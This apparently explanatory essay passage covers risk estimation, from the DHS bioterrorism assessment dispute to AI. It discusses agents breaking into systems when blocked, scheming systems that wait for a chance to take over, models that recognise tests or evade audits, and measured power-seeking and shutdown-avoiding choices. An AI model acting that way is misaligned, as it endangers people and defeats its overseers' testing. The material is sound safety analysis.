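The two sides also disagreed about whether to use ranges of probabilities. For each choice, the experts' answers became a range of possible probabilities, and Battelle drew 500 sets of values from these ranges. The committee showed that the averages alone determine the overall probability of each number of deaths, so it advised DHS to drop the ranges. DHS wanted to keep them because they show how unsure the experts are. The committee was right about a single attack, but ranges matter when the same attacker acts more than once. Suppose an analyst gives each of two targets a 50% chance of being chosen. If the attacker tosses a coin each time, the chance that two attacks both go to the first target is 25%. If the attacker has a fixed favourite and the analyst doesn't know which it is, the chance is 50%. The uncertainty is aleatory in the first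 case and epistemic in the second, where the attacker's preference plays the same role as the patient's gene in the earlier example.

### Models of an attacker who chooses

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* sets out the three replacements the committee offered. One is a decision tree drawn from the terrorist's point of view. It keeps most of the DHS stages but treats the defenders' actions as uncertain and has the terrorist choose whatever does the most expected damage.

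Brown, Carlyle and Wood, of the Naval Postgraduate School, supplied another, the defender-attacker-defender model. It has three steps:

1. The defender makes large investments, d, such as buying vaccine. These are too big to hide.
2. The attacker sees them and picks the attack, a, that will do the most damage.
3. The defender limits the damage with some response, m, using whatever the earlier investments made available.

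Writing D for the damage before any response and M for the amount that the response prevents, the defender's problem is

min over d, max over a, min over m of [D(d, a) − M(d, a, m)].

An analyst solves this by working backward, starting with the best response to each attack under each investment. The analyst then identifies the most harmful attack for each investment and chooses the investment whose worst attack does the least harm. Experts don't have to estimate how likely an attack is. If the attacker does best by dividing effort among several attacks, the calculation gives the proportions.

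Parnell, who chaired the committee, later developed a version with colleagues that reintroduces some chance events. In *Intelligent adversary risk analysis*, the attacker still decides, but whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does are uncertain. The paper demonstrates the model on a bioterrorism problem with made-up data.

The committee's remaining proposal combined game theory with statistics. Because nobody knows exactly what each outcome is worth to each side, the analyst generates many possible sets of values, solves the game for each, and records how often a given decision is best.

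### The Department's defence

DHS (2008) rejected the claim that it had ignored terrorists' intelligence. It said its experts had discussed what terrorists want and how they decide, and had taken this into account in their probabilities. It also said that one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had agreed at a 2007 meeting that analysts could do this. Battelle's scoring of agents partly supports the Department, because lethality was one of the factors. But that shows only that the experts considered consequences when they chose their probabilities, which still did not change when an analyst changed the defences in the model.

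DHS had a stronger objection to the proposed replacements. An attacker who always picks the most damaging option has to know which one that is, and the US government couldn't always predict this after ten years of modelling. A realistic model would need data on how much damage the terrorists *believe* each option would do, and DHS said that no such data existed. The committee answered part of this objection: if terrorists pursue something other than maximum deaths, they will cause no more deaths than the model predicts, so its results err on the side of caution. But the results may be far too cautious, and a defender who spends money preparing for an attack that nobody can plan has less to spend on more realistic ones.

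DHS also released a poll of seven risk experts. Five agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees are useful for assessing terrorism risk. The other two had reservations about relying on these methods alone, but wanted to supplement them rather than replace them. DHS had commissioned the poll, and its questions were about the methods in general, not the 2006 assessment.

Ezell and von Winterfeldt, who ran the poll, developed the defence in a 2010 paper with Bennett, who had managed the assessment at DHS. They treat the probability of an attack as a credence, which can make sense even if the terrorists have already decided what to attack.

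The paper argues that refusing to give numbers also causes problems, and gives an example from 1951. US intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, told the State Department that he had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, much higher than its staff had assumed. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 in favour to 80 to 20 against. The paper admits that absolute probabilities of attack are very hard to get from experts, but says that comparisons are easier. A tool that Battelle prepared for the 2008 assessment used such comparisons. If an expert called three options 25%, 50% and 75% less likely than the most likely one, the probabilities would be 0.4 for the most likely option and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the others.

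On attackers who adapt, Ezell and colleagues say that every probability depends on what one already knows, including the current defences. They say analysts should therefore start from the defences in place and reassess when these change. For example, fitting airliners with protection against shoulder-fired missiles might deter people from trying to use such missiles. They add that a defender often can't tell whether an adversary has noticed a new defence, so they suggest showing decision makers the old and new estimates together.

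This answers the complaint that assigning probabilities to attackers' choices makes no sense, but it also supports most of what the committee wanted, because anyone comparing defences needs a new attack probability for each one.

### Hardening one of two targets

A small example shows how much this matters. An attacker will strike target A with probability 0.8 or target B with probability 0.2, and succeeds half the time at either. The chance of a successful attack is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50. The defender then hardens A, which cuts the chance of success there to 0.1. If the probabilities of choice stay the same, the overall risk falls to

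0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

If the attacker notices and switches to B, it is still 0.50, and the money was wasted. Suppose the same money could instead cut the chance of success at both targets to 0.3.

| Defence | Risk if choices stay at 80% and 20% | Risk if the attacker picks the weaker target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 (equally weak) |
| All on A | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Split between A and B | 0.30 | 0.30 (equally weak) |

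Assuming fixed probabilities would lead the defender to spend everything on A, but the defender should split the money against an attacker who switches. The assumption therefore leads to the wrong defence as well as an underestimate of the risk.

A defender who isn't sure whether hardening A will make the attacker switch can assign a credence, s, to a switch, as Ezell and colleagues would. If the defender hardens A, the risk is then 0.18 + 0.32s. This is more than 0.30 when s is above 0.375, in which case splitting the money is better.

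The defender can also work out the probability that the attacker will switch targets from what the attacker might want. Suppose the attacker values a success at A v times as much as a success at B, and picks the target for which the value of success multiplied by its probability is higher. With no new defences, the attacker chooses A if v is above 1. If A is hardened, the attacker chooses it only if v is above 5, because success is then five times as likely at B. The defender doesn't know v, but thinks there is an 80% chance that it is above 1 and a 30% chance that it is above 5. Hardening A therefore lowers the probability that the attacker will choose it from 0.8 to 0.3, and the risk becomes 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.38, which is still higher than if the defender splits the money.

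This is a small version of adversarial risk analysis, described in *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025). Analysts simulate the attacker's problem to get a probability for each action, then look for the defence that does best against that forecast. Researchers have applied the method to piracy, roadside bombs and computer security, though it takes a lot of computing. The probability of a choice is an output of the analysis, as the committee demanded, and still expresses the defender's uncertainty, as Ezell and colleagues wanted. Probabilistic risk assessment as a whole also outlasted the dispute, and the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) lists it among the available methods.

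The probability of success given an attempt caused much less trouble. Ezell and colleagues write risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that an attack succeeds, times the losses if it does, and say that most people find the first of these the hardest to estimate. Defenders can measure the probability of success more directly, for instance by having a team play the attackers and counting how often it gets through. But the result holds only for attackers with similar skill and timing, and real attackers may wait for a day when a guard is ill.

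### Where an AI agent differs from a terrorist

An AI agent resembles the attacker in this example because it can respond to safeguards. Suppose that when an agent can't finish its task by permitted means, it sometimes breaks into system A and less often into system B. Estimating the effect of blocking A by subtracting A's share from the old rate of harm would repeat the mistake that produced 0.18, because the agent could break into B more often once A is blocked.

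Researchers with access to an AI model can measure how far it adapts by putting copies of it in the same situation thousands of times with A open, then again with A blocked, and counting what they do. DHS couldn't have the same terrorist group plan the same attack a thousand times, with and without a new defence. If the model never tries B in 3,000 runs with A blocked, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on its chance of doing so in that situation. Researchers can also read the reasoning that a model writes down and examine its internal workings, whereas intelligence analysts usually have to guess at a group's plans from fragments. All of this evidence is less informative if the model can recognise the test, or if there is a system C that the testers didn't think of.

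An AI agent may also have no hostile aim. The defender-attacker-defender model assumes that the attacker tries to maximise exactly what the defender tries to minimise, which is reasonable for a group that wants to kill as many people as possible. An agent that is only trying to complete its task might respond to a block on A by asking for permission, giving up or trying B, and a model that always assumes the most damaging response could greatly overstate the risk. Adversarial risk analysis suits such an agent better, because it allows for uncertainty about the agent's goals, and researchers can check the forecasts by running the agent repeatedly. But an agent with no interest in doing harm can still do a great deal of it if the easiest way to finish the task involves someone else's computers.

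## One AI system run for sixty months

The AI researcher David Krueger once argued that if SketchyBot, an imaginary AI system, had a 5% chance of destroying the world in one month of running, it would have about a 95% chance of doing so in five years. As with the pumps, its chance of getting through sixty months is 0.95^60, or 4.6%. Krueger later retracted the argument. The argument assumes that the 5% is all chance variation from month to month. Some of it, perhaps most, could be ignorance about what kind of system SketchyBot is, which doesn't compound because SketchyBot is the same kind of system every month.

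### What the 5% could mean

Krueger's first calculation is correct for a system whose risk of disaster each month is independent of earlier months. This could be true of SketchyBot if an unusual input could trigger destructive behavior in any month, and each month's inputs were unrelated to the last. The total risk over five years would then be 95.4%. After a year without a disaster, the risk over the following five years would still be 95.4%.

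But suppose SketchyBot is either harmless or certain to destroy the world as soon as someone turns it on, and an assessor has a 5% credence that it is destructive. The risk is again 5% in the first month, but it is also 5% over five years or fifty, and it falls to zero if the first month passes without harm.

An agent might also wait for its chance. Say the assessor has a 5% credence that SketchyBot would destroy the world at its first real opportunity, such as a serious lapse in security, and that an opportunity arises in 2% of months. The risk over sixty months is

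0.05 × (1 − 0.98^60) ≈ 3.5%.

Here 5% is the limit that the total risk approaches as people keep running SketchyBot, not the monthly risk. The first month's risk is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%.

| Risk of disaster | Fresh chance every month | Acts at once or never | Waits for an opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first month | 5% | 5% | 0.1% |
| In the first year | 46% | 5% | 1.1% |
| In five years | 95.4% | 5% | 3.5% |
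| In ten years | 99.8% | 5% | 4.6% |
| In the five years after a clean first year | 95.4% | 0% | 2.8% |

Clean months are weak evidence about a system that waits for an opportunity. After twelve of them, Bayes' rule lowers the assessor's credence that SketchyBot is destructive from 5% to only about 4.0%, because SketchyBot has probably not had an opportunity yet. Given a clean year, there is a 79% chance that no opportunity arose, in which case the credence should still be 5%, and a 21% chance that one arose and SketchyBot let it pass, in which case the credence should be zero. The 4.0% is the weighted average of the two. An assessor who checks the records and finds that no opportunity arose should go back to 5%.

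Krueger explained the mistake as a confusion of aleatory with epistemic uncertainty. Readers correctly replied that independence is what matters. Random events during training might permanently settle whether a system is safe. The outcome would be pure chance, but the risk wouldn't compound with use because those events happen only once. Conversely, a system might mishandle a fixed 1% of all possible questions, with no visible pattern. The uncertainty is then about a fixed fact, yet sixty unrelated questions carry a 45% chance of at least one failure, while asking one question sixty times carries a 1% chance.

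The labels can also change when the risk doesn't. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) proposes calling uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, and aleatory otherwise. Under that definition, a new method for inspecting AI systems would make some of the aleatory uncertainty about SketchyBot epistemic, but the five-year risk would stay the same until somebody used the method.

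### One formula for all three

Let p be SketchyBot's chance of causing a disaster in a given month. Treat p as fixed but unknown, and give each possible value a weight equal to the assessor's credence in it. Then

chance of disaster within n months = average of 1 − (1 − p)^n over the possible values of p.

A system with a fresh chance of harm every month has all its weight on p = 0.05. A system that acts at once or never has 5% of its weight on p = 1 and 95% on p = 0. The waiting system has 5% on p = 0.02 and 95% on p = 0.

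As with abacavir, compounding the average gives the wrong answer. For the waiting system, it gives 5.8% over sixty months, above the 5% ceiling.

If only the first month's risk is known, and it is 5%, the five-year risk could be anywhere from 5% to 95.4%. Because (1 − p)^n is convex in p, spreading the credence over several values of p with the same average always raises the chance of survival. The five-year risk is therefore highest, at 95.4%, when the monthly draws are independent, and lowest, at 5%, when the system acts at once or never.

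After k clean months, the chance of m more is the average of (1 − p)^(k+m) divided by the average of (1 − p)^k, with both averages taken over the prior for p. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) applies this to assessors who can justify only part of a prior. An assessor might be able to say how likely p is to fall in each of a few ranges, but not where it lies within a range. The method searches all the priors that fit those beliefs for the one that gives the lowest chance of m more clean months.

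An assessor might be 95% sure that SketchyBot is harmless but have no idea what p would be otherwise. After a clean year, the risk over the next five years is highest if p is about 3% a month. If p were much higher, the disaster would probably have happened already, and if it were much lower, the disaster might well not happen in those five years. Even at 3% a month, the five-year risk is only 3.0%. The assessor can therefore put an upper limit on the risk without knowing how often opportunities arise.

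That limit still depends on p staying constant and on the months being independent given p. Salako and Muhammad cite work in which small departures from independence greatly changed the results. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if tests may be correlated, a long enough run of failure-free tests can reduce a cautious assessor's confidence that a program meets its target, unless the assessor gives some credence to the program being free of faults.

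Krueger still took seriously the possibility that the risk is roughly constant, since a system that isn't dangerous at first might become so at any moment, for example by escaping its confinement or coming up with a dangerous idea. One reader suggested estimating the chance that a system becomes dangerous during its planned life, because people have better intuitions about that than about a risk per second. Krueger replied that timing still matters, because people may want to run a risky system for a limited period, and a distant danger leaves time to prepare.

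Timing also matters because operators can change how often opportunities arise. If they tighten security so that opportunities arise in 0.1% of months instead of 2%, the waiting system's five-year risk falls from 3.5% to 0.3%. But a clean year then lowers the credence that the system is destructive only from 5% to 4.9%, so it supports keeping SketchyBot confined much more than releasing it. If the operators relax security because of the clean year and an opportunity arises the next day, the risk that day is 4.9%.

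### Can a single event have a probability?

SketchyBot can destroy the world only once, and philosophers disagree about what the probability of a single event means, or whether it means anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out the main positions.

The mathematician Richard von Mises defined probability as the limit that a frequency approaches in an endless sequence of trials. A probability therefore describes the whole sequence rather than any one member, so von Mises wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". On this view, it is meaningless to say that SketchyBot has a 5% chance of destroying the world. One could say only that if a developer kept building systems by the same process forever, 5% of them would destroy the world.

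The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that von Mises's view rules out more than he said. A million people are not an endless sequence either, so their death rate would not be a probability. A pump's failure rate would also not be a probability, since no plant will start a pump infinitely many times. Anyone who dismisses SketchyBot's 5% for von Mises's reason must also dismiss the pump's figure, or explain why an imaginary endless sequence is acceptable for pumps but not for AI systems.

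Karl Popper wanted single events to have probabilities because quantum mechanics seems to require them. A physicist will say, for example, that a particular radium atom has a 50% chance of decaying within 1,600 years. Popper called such a probability a propensity, meaning a tendency of a physical set-up to produce a certain outcome. In the 1950s he said that the set-up had to be repeatable, and that the propensity would appear as a frequency over many repetitions. By 1990 he thought that a propensity could belong to the whole physical situation on one occasion.

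Under the earlier version, SketchyBot's 5% could be a property of the training process, if repeating that process would produce a destructive system one time in twenty. Under the later version, the trained SketchyBot has its own propensity. If it either acts destructively at once or never does, that propensity is 100% or zero, and the 5% describes only the assessor's uncertainty about which.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined someone's probability for an event as the amount they would exchange for a prize of 1 if the event happens. This definition doesn't require the event to be repeatable, so each way of reading SketchyBot's 5% makes sense as a credence. Bets on the end of the world are awkward because nobody would be left to collect. The usual remedy is to ask what price someone thinks is fair, whether or not they bet.

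Credences also have to be consistent with each other, and Krueger's original inference makes them inconsistent if SketchyBot acts either at once or never. In that case, "wrecked within a month" and "wrecked within five years" are the same event. If SketchyBot threatened a company instead of the world, people could settle bets on these outcomes. Someone who priced a one-dollar bet on the first at 5 cents and on the second at 95 cents would let an opponent buy the first, sell the second and make 90 cents whatever happened.

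This kind of consistency doesn't make 5% the right number. In de Finetti's tradition, a person has to follow the rules of probability and update on new evidence, but may start almost anywhere, including at 0.001% or 60%. Evidence for a particular number has to come from facts such as how similar systems behaved or what the training rewarded. Credence lets people speak of the risk of a one-off decision, and they need it when deciding whether to run SketchyBot. How much weight the figure deserves depends on the evidence behind it, and frequencies are often the best evidence.

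### The first critical try

Some people who worry about advanced AI say that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". (Alignment means giving an AI system the aims its developers intend.) The argument runs as follows:

1. At some point, developers will build a system that could kill or disempower everyone if it tried.
2. From then on, safety depends on what the system chooses to do and no longer on what it is able to do.
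3. Nobody can test that choice directly without giving the system a real chance to take over.
4. If it does take over, nobody can go back and fix the mistake.

In SketchyBot's terms, the critical try is the first month with a real opportunity, and the clean months before it had none.

Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, points out that much of this is true of ordinary actions. A sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try at not being poisoned. People accept this risk because poison is so unlikely, and whether a failure would be final doesn't affect how likely it is. Developers can also learn from failures that aren't final, such as when they catch an AI trying and failing to take over.

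Carlsmith also gives the example of a small experiment near a supervolcano. Scientists might think it has a 10% chance of causing an eruption only because they don't know that no version of the experiment could cause one. In that case, they wouldn't need great skill to survive it. Running an AI system that might be scheming, or pretending to be aligned in order to gain power later, could be similar. The training method may never produce schemers, and then running the system would be safe even though nobody had good enough reason to be sure of it.

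Carlsmith then asks who would be making the critical choice, and describes four possibilities:

- One AI could take over without help from any other.
- A group of AIs could take over if they coordinated.
- Many AIs could disempower people by each seizing power within a short period, without coordinating.
- The same could happen over a long period.

Carlsmith thinks the world should try never to give any single AI that much power. Keeping that power from a coordinated group of AIs is harder, because people may need powerful AIs to hold other AIs in check. Cutting the channels between AIs could help, but not against many AIs acting separately in a short period. Incidents spread over a longer period are easier to deal with, since people would have time to notice the first and respond before the next.

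The phrase "one-off decision" fits the single AI but not the slow series. A rate of incidents would be useful for the slow series, because the risk there depends on how often AIs seize power, how quickly people recover and how closely one incident follows another. Even with a single AI, there may be no definite first try. A takeover's chance of success could rise gradually from one model to the next, and an AI might gamble on a 30% chance or wait for better odds.

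In a later essay, Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to train and test a system on inputs where it can do no great damage, and hope it behaves equally well on inputs where it could. It only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet. People make similar judgements about each other all the time, as when someone trusts a friend who has never had a chance to kill them. But the more capable a system is, the fewer inputs are safe to test it on, because more of them give it a dangerous option.

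Before release, developers can try again many times. A plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog has researchers audit a model while they build it, look for the cause of any warning sign, rewind the later stages of training as far as necessary and make another attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of producing a dangerous model, and the audits catch nine out of ten dangerous models and never reject a safe one. The model that finally passes is dangerous with probability

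(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%,

however many attempts it took. This is a big improvement on 20%. But the dangerous models that remain are the ones that the audits can't recognise, and more attempts of the same kind won't remove them. The figure gets worse if researchers learn to train models that pass the audits without being any safer.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that people will probably survive where they can see problems and fix them by trial and error, so anyone trying to reduce the risk should concentrate on the cases where trial and error fails. That can be good advice even if those cases are rare, and it doesn't help anyone estimate how rare they are.

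### The 2026 exchange on irretrievability

In May 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, restated the one-try argument in *Irretrievability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay argues that what people learn from weaker systems has to carry over to conditions they have never met, and that if it doesn't carry over well enough, they won't get another attempt. Critics had accused Yudkowsky of inferring from "you have to get it right the first time" that "you can't learn anything beforehand", a claim the essay rejects.

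One of its examples is NASA's Mars Observer, which cost $813 million. Engineers had experience from earlier probes, could test on the ground, and knew the relevant physics very well, but they lost contact with the craft after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors had leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. No ground test had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky adds that a project can be one-shot even if many of its parts can be retried. The founders of a shoe company, for example, can keep redesigning the shoe until the money runs out, but most get only one attempt at the company.

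Some readers replied that they had never denied any of this, and that the real disagreement is over how much carries over, which the essay gives no way to measure. Others noticed that its military example is also compatible with a single attempt having good odds. France relied on the Maginot Line and had no second chance when Germany attacked through the Ardennes in 1940, but the German plan was a one-time gamble too, and it succeeded.

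Another reader thought the main question was what a failure of alignment would look like. If it produces a system that aims to seize power, recovery may be impossible. If the system instead cheats on tasks or handles unfamiliar situations badly, people can probably shut it down and try again.

Someone also asked whether there is any extinction threat that people get more than one chance to stop. The best answer gave the example of an asteroid that leaves time to launch two interceptors. A critical try is one that can itself prevent further tries, as switching on a hostile superintelligence might. The asteroid only sets a deadline, and the first launch isn't a critical try because its failure doesn't prevent the second.

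Under that definition, whether a harm is final is separate from how its risk adds up. A failed parachute is usually final for the jumper, but parachute failures still have a rate, and someone who jumps twice as often runs about twice the risk. When a harm is final, we can't let it happen a few times in order to count it. This makes data harder to get, but a probability can still be meaningful. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to distrust estimates based only on safe tests. It doesn't establish that the risk from a given system is high, or that it can't be estimated.

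### New models, copies and changes of motive

People who survive the first critical try may face others. In a separate online discussion, one person argued that the risk from a powerful AI comes only once, because an AI that turned out friendly would want to keep its goals. Another replied that the risk could still compound, because the AI might upgrade itself or design a successor and make the same kind of mistake that people could have made with the original. Or it might stay friendly until some rare situation irreversibly changed that.

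If every new model is a fresh draw, the mixture formula still applies, with n counting models instead of months. Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months, each with a 5% chance of being the kind that acts at once. If the draws are independent, the risk over five years is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. But successive models from one developer share much of their training. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that the developer's method is flawed. If it is, half its models are destructive; otherwise none are. The first model's risk is 5%, as before, but the risk over ten models is only 10%. If the first model turns out harmless, the probability that the method is flawed falls to 5.3%, and the second model's risk is 2.6%.

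This supports Carlsmith's view that each further leap to new dangerous inputs is a separate try, but that an initial success is evidence about later leaps. The strength of that evidence depends on how similar the models are. Engineers of self-driving cars have the same problem whenever the software changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for using safe driving before a change to argue for safety after it, assuming the change was an improvement. That assumption is risky for AI models, because a more capable model may be better in most ways but also able to exploit an opportunity that its predecessor couldn't.

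The same paper describes staged deployment, in which developers restrict a vehicle's use at first and relax the limits as it builds a record of safe operation. This helps catch a fault such as misjudging wet roads, which the vehicle will encounter early, but it is less useful for an agent that waits for a serious opportunity to cause harm, because the early stages are designed to exclude such opportunities.

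If the series of new models never ends, the risk per model has to keep falling. With independent draws, the total risk stays below 100% only if the individual risks add up to a finite number. Halving the risk each time, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, gives a total of 9.7% over an endless series. Dividing 5% by the model's number isn't enough, because the total reaches 31% after a thousand models and then slowly approaches 100%.

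Copies of one model share a disposition, so their risks are not independent. Running a hundred copies of the waiting SketchyBot would bring the first opportunity sooner, with an 87% chance of at least one in the first month if the copies' opportunities were independent. But the total risk could never exceed the 5% credence that SketchyBot is destructive. If each copy instead had its own independent 5% chance of causing harm in the first month, that month's risk would be 99.4%.

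A change of motive is the case closest to Krueger's original calculation. Suppose long tasks, new memories or contact with other agents can shift what a system pursues, and each month brings a roughly independent chance of a harmful shift. Then the risk compounds, and a year without harm is little evidence that the next year will be safe. Restarting the system from its original state would undo any shift stored in its memory, which is one reason to prefer short runs.

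### When a catastrophe is like a one-off decision

"One-off decision" is the right description when something settled once, and shared by every use, determines whether the harm occurs. It fits well for a system with fixed aims that would take a rare opportunity to cause harm whenever one came. Running that system for more months or in more copies only brings that opportunity closer. Assessors should estimate the probability that the system has this disposition separately from how often opportunities will arise, because a per-month average mixes the two.

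The description is wrong for a system whose harmful acts depend on details that vary from use to use, such as the wording of a request, even if the acts are deliberate and the results permanent. It is also wrong for a system that would act on only some of its opportunities. If a destructive SketchyBot would take every opportunity, seeing SketchyBot pass one up would show that it isn't destructive. If a destructive SketchyBot would take one in ten, the assessor's credence that it is destructive falls only from 5% to 4.5% after it passes up one opportunity, and is still 1.8% after ten.

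## Forecasts of rare harmful answers from language models

SketchyBot's monthly risk was invented, and an assessor could only assign credences to its possible values. Researchers can, however, measure how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer to a single question. This is the strongest case for a per-use harm probability in AI, because the model produces each answer partly by chance.

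### Chance in every answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, and the computer draws one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. Suppose a dangerous request has a 99.9% chance of getting a reply that opens with a refusal and a 0.1% chance of getting one that opens with "Sure". If half the replies that open with "Sure" give useful instructions, and no refusal does, the request has a 0.05% chance, or one in 2,000, of getting a harmful answer.

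Sampling is a source of aleatory uncertainty. The same request can get different answers, and because the computer makes fresh draws each time, the answer in one conversation doesn't affect the answer in another. The computer's random numbers usually come from a fixed procedure, so someone who knew its starting state could predict the answer, but this is no more reason to reject the term "aleatory" here than it was for a thrown die. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. Operators can remove the chance by setting it to zero, which makes the model always take the most likely token.

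Testers who look at only one answer per request can miss many requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

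### From near misses to a forecast

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the query produces a specified behavior. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many answers and counting how many show the behavior. If the behavior is writing one particular sentence, they can calculate the probability directly by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens.

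A developer might test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. The worst of those billions will probably be worse than anything in the test. The method of Jones and colleagues uses the near misses in the test to forecast how much worse:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and makes tiny probabilities easier to compare.
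3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S(ψ), the share of all queries that would score higher, and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.
4. For a deployment of n queries, extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, and convert that score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶. The line then implies that each further tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, 6/8. One query in 10,000 should therefore have a probability above 10^−4.5 (about one in 32,000), and one in 100,000 should have a probability above 10^−3.4 (about one in 2,400).

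The line gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability in a deployment, and of the share of queries above any chosen threshold. It also gives the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behavior, if each gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

This is the formula for the pumps, except that each use has its own p. A few high-risk queries can dominate the result, as in this invented deployment of a million queries:

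| Kind of query | Number | Chance of harm on each | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999,990 | 1 in a billion | 0.1% |
| High-risk | 10 | 1 in 20 | 40.1% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 million on average | 40.2% |

Ten queries out of a million account for nearly all the risk, and a random test set of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including any of them.

The risk can also come from many queries that are each nearly safe. If a model answers a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of harm, it will give one harmful answer a day on average and has a 63% chance of giving at least one on any given day. Jones and colleagues found that the combined risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

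### How accurate the forecasts were

To test for dangerous information, Jones and colleagues chose ten chemicals and nine biological substances. They had an AI model write 100,000 queries about each, then used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the results for far more queries. They tested two Claude models, each before and after safety training. Most of the experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions, or a keyword in it, because calculating that takes little compute.

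To study misaligned actions, the researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible answers, one of which was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

The table converts the reported average errors from powers of ten into the factor by which a forecast is typically off. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest.

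| What they forecast | Typical error, line through top ten | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of the harmful sentence | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries likely to produce the keyword | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence (1,000 test queries) | 20-fold | 320-fold |
| Highest chance of a misaligned choice | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
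| Share of system prompts that make a misaligned choice likely | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

A 50-fold error would be poor in a forecast of pump reliability, but many of these probabilities were extremely small. In the first row, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. With 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close. The small errors for misaligned choices are less impressive, because on some questions the test had already turned up a prompt that made the misaligned answer likely. On the other questions, the typical error was 1.5-fold. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that choosing an answer on a two-option test is very different from seizing power with real tools.

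The forecasts covered deployments up to a thousand times larger than the tests. Forecasting from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would mean covering a deployment a million times larger. The researchers expect the method to extend that far, but checking this would have required generating a billion queries.

### Estimating very small probabilities

The Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of AI safety, had already posed a closely related problem. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call it low probability estimation. Let M be a model, D a precisely specified distribution of inputs, and C a check that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The task is to estimate

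P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x a random input from D,

when this probability is too small to estimate by running the model on random inputs. Wu and Hilton set the temperature to zero, so all the chance comes from the inputs, as it does for reactor software.

Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) describes the experiments. The "catastrophe" was a tiny model ranking some arbitrary word, such as "tree", as its most likely next token. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method had only enough computing power for about 100,000 runs. Methods based on a model's internal workings, which the center had hoped would do best, did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

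Importance sampling means sampling from a different distribution, in which the rare event is common, and then correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues use it to estimate the risk from a single query. They alter a model's internal signals to make an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose half of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the unsafe version was 5,000 times more likely than the original to give each of them. The estimated risk is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. At that risk, 500 answers sampled directly from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones. In their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for the same accuracy.

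These estimates also depended heavily on wording. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword it 25 times without trying to trick Phi-4, and the worst version had a 19% chance. A low elicitation probability for one query is therefore weak evidence that other queries with the same meaning also have a low probability.

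They also used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and this worked well. But because they split the rewordings at random, almost every request had versions in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can handle new wordings of familiar requests, but not whether it can handle new kinds of request.

### When a forecast comes out too low

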